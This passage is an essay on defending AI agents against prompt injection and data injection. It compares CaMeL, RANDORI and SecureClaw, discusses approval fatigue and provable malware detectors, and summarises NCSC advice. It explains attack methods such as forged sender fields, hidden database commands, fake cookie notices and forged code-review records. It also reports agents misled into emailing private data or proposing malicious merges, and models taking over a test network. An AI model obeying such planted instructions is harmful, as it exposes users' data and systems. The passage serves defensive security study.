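In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025), who work for a security company, cite a figure that CaMeL completes 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, but they report no test of their own. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, trying each task three times, with the security policies on and off.

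| Model | Policies | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Separating the two models stopped nearly all the attacks. The policies stopped the rest, but almost halved the number of completed tasks. An owner who switched them on for every task would lose a lot of useful work to prevent a few attacks, which may make sense for payments but not for summaries.

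About two thirds of the attacks were easy for CaMeL to stop because they needed a tool that the user's task didn't involve. For example, a program that summarises recent transactions has no step that sends money. In both cases where such an attack succeeded anyway, the user had asked the assistant to follow the instructions in a file. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out almost any instruction it found there, which gave the attacker back the freedom that CaMeL is meant to remove.

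Garby and colleagues developed a competing system, RANDORI, which lets the planning model approve particular uses of untrusted data before it starts. With GPT-5.2, RANDORI completed 36 of 48 tasks with its checks on. Across three models, it stopped all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both cases, the user had asked it to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Keeping commands separate from data can't stop these attacks, because the user wanted the assistant to act on whatever the file contained.

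### What CaMeL leaves uncovered

An attacker who can't change the assistant's task may still be able to feed it false information. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested attacks of this kind in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. The attacks disguise the attacker's text as trusted data, such as the name of an email's sender, so the assistant still does what the user asked but relies on forged data.

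With no added defence, 49.1% of these 108 attacks succeeded against an assistant built on GPT-5.2, compared with 0.2% of ordinary prompt injections. One commercial-style input filter detected 34.9% of the ordinary injections and none of the new attacks. Only CaMeL's strict mode stopped every attack. This mode also tracks indirect influence, such as untrusted data determining which branch of a program runs. Every other defence, including CaMeL's less strict modes, let through between 22.2% and 50.0% of the attacks.

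The design is also harder to apply to assistants that operate a computer through its screen, because the planning model has to write its program without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model prepared many branches in advance, for instance in case a website showed a cookie notice. Leading models kept at most 57% of their usual performance. An attacker could still place a fake cookie notice in an advertisement and get the assistant to click it. Policies are little help here, because the same click might close a notice, log in or delete data.

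Several CaMeL assistants can also be less secure together than each is alone. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up one assistant that read a database, another that sent messages and a third that coordinated them. The coordinator passed text from the database to the messaging assistant as part of a request. The messaging assistant treated the whole request as trusted, so a hidden command in the database made it email private data to an outsider. Such failures were rare on a wider set of tasks, where attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each assistant used it separately, and never when the researchers kept instructions and data apart in messages between assistants.

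CaMeL's checks can also contain mistakes. Garby and colleagues found that if a program skipped a step because of a secret's value, the secret could affect a variable without the interpreter detecting it. CaMeL has no mathematical proof that rules out such leaks. *SoK* (2026) adds that several permitted steps can combine into a forbidden one. For example, one policy might let the assistant save customer records in a shared folder, and another might let contractors read that folder.

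### Asking a person

Human approval can prevent an irreversible mistake, but people tire of approving requests. The DeepMind researchers list this fatigue among CaMeL's weaknesses, and Willison notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. Approval requests also have the same base-rate problem as alarms. If only one request in 10,000 is malicious, clicking "yes" is safe the other 9,999 times, and users may learn to do it without checking.

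An assistant should ask the user for approval only when a mistake would matter. Tallam and Miller suggest letting it read low-risk information without asking, requiring a quick confirmation before it uses untrusted data to change the user's files, and requiring stronger approval for payments and other irreversible actions.

Human approval also has to be informed to protect a system. Choi and colleagues used a forged record of a code review to get three coding assistants to propose merging malicious code. All three asked for permission first, but their explanations relied on the forged record, so the change looked safe. A developer could have caught the malicious code by checking it separately, but the assistant was supposed to save them that work.

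Software can at least ensure that the approved action is the one that happens. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, describe a system that ties each approval to an action's exact recipient, content and other details. A separate program checks the approval before acting and rejects the action if any detail has changed. On the AgentDojo benchmark, 0.64% of attacks succeeded against this system, compared with 31.48% against an unprotected assistant. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. The system prevents an attacker from changing the recipient after approval, but not from persuading somebody to approve the wrong one.

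### Detectors with provable properties

Some detectors come with a mathematical guarantee against a particular kind of evasion. In a monotonic malware detector, adding a feature to a file can never lower its score. If file x′ has at least as much of every measured feature as file x, then

f(x) ≤ f(x′)

where f is the score for how malicious a file looks. A linear detector has this property if none of its weights is negative. Nobody could get a file past such a detector just by adding harmless-looking features, as Skylight did when it appended text from a video game to malware. The inserted pieces of harmless code that fooled Android detectors wouldn't work either, as long as they only added features.

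The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who removes or rewrites features, for instance by packing the file. It also covers only the features the detector measures, which may not increase when content is added to the file. For example, adding text lowers the proportion of code in a file, so a monotonic detector can't treat a high proportion of code as suspicious.

A monotonic detector has to ignore evidence that a file is harmless, which makes it less accurate on ordinary files. Suppose an ordinary detector catches 90% of undisguised malware but none that is disguised with added features, while a monotonic detector with the same false alarm rate catches 75% of both kinds. The monotonic detector catches more malware only if more than a sixth of it is disguised this way. An operator could run both, but the second detector would add false alarms of its own.

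Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the verdict on a particular input:

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ no larger than r

One way to prove that a detector's verdict will hold against a limited amount of tampering is to divide a file into 20 blocks, let a model judge each block separately, and flag the file if more than half of the blocks look malicious. If 15 do, an attacker who overwrites four blocks can change at most four votes, so at least 11 blocks still look malicious and the detector still flags the file. The verdict therefore holds against any changes to four blocks, including changes nobody has anticipated.

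But the proof covers only overwritten blocks, so an attacker who appends ten harmless ones can get a tie of 15 to 15, and the file escapes. If only 11 of the original blocks had looked malicious, the proof wouldn't have covered even one overwritten block. Each judgement also uses only a twentieth of the file, so the detector may miss malware that a model reading the whole file would recognise. Proofs for images usually cover only small changes to pixels, so they don't apply to a picture that someone has rotated or redrawn.

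### The National Cyber Security Centre's advice

The NCSC's advice of December 2026 covers much more than detectors. After OpenAI's models had taken over the Zero Energy test network, the agency's Peter Haigh told organisations to take services off the internet if they don't need to be on it, and to know what remains connected and who is responsible for it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he also advised them to:

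- fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days
- monitor continuously and respond quickly to suspicious activity
- make sure they can isolate and restore a compromised system while essential services keep running
- take old systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them properly
- protect administrators' accounts, test their backups and practise responding to an attack.

Much of this helps even if an attack goes undetected. An intruder can't directly attack an unreachable service, and a tested backup limits the damage from an attack on a reachable one. Faster patching can also greatly reduce exposure. In the earlier exposure model, cutting the repair time from five days to 12 hours lowers exposure from 33% to about 5%, if attackers take ten days to find each new weakness and start only after the defender fixes the last one. Patching that quickly is hard for a small company, and a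 rushed patch can break a service that customers depend on.

Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice is new, but said it had become more urgent. Figures from the NCSC's annual report, cited in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, support his emphasis on familiar weaknesses. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began with attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on remote services. The figure doesn't show how many of these incidents the advice would have prevented.

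In November, the NCSC published separate advice about automated attack tools, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* summarises. It recommends rate limits, error messages that reveal nothing an attacking agent could use, and tripwires, such as fake login details stored where no legitimate user would look. Tripwires avoid most of the false alarms that make ordinary detectors hard to use, because almost nobody except an intruder has a reason to touch them. But they don't detect an intruder who never comes across them.

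### Are imperfect detectors still worth having?

Willison argues that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the 1% that gets through. This is a strong argument when one attacker can keep trying.

The same detector is much more useful against 10,000 unskilled attackers who each try once, because it stops about 9,900 of them. Many real attackers, such as those who reused FRUITSHELL's comment word for word, do little more than copy a known trick, which even a weak filter may recognise. Nasr and colleagues recommend filters partly for this reason.

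Penalties for failed attempts can make a detector more useful, because attackers then have a harder time searching for an input it misses. An alarm also gives the defender a chance to step in, and a filter can reduce the number of malicious requests that reach a human approver. But these benefits may not justify a filter that blocks as much ordinary work as PIGuard did.

A spam filter has to identify unwanted messages, and a malware scanner has to identify harmful programs. For these, an imperfect detector is often the best defence available. The owner of an assistant that can make payments can also set payment limits and approval rules. A detector can still reduce the number of attacks, but the owner should choose those limits and rules on the assumption that some will get through.
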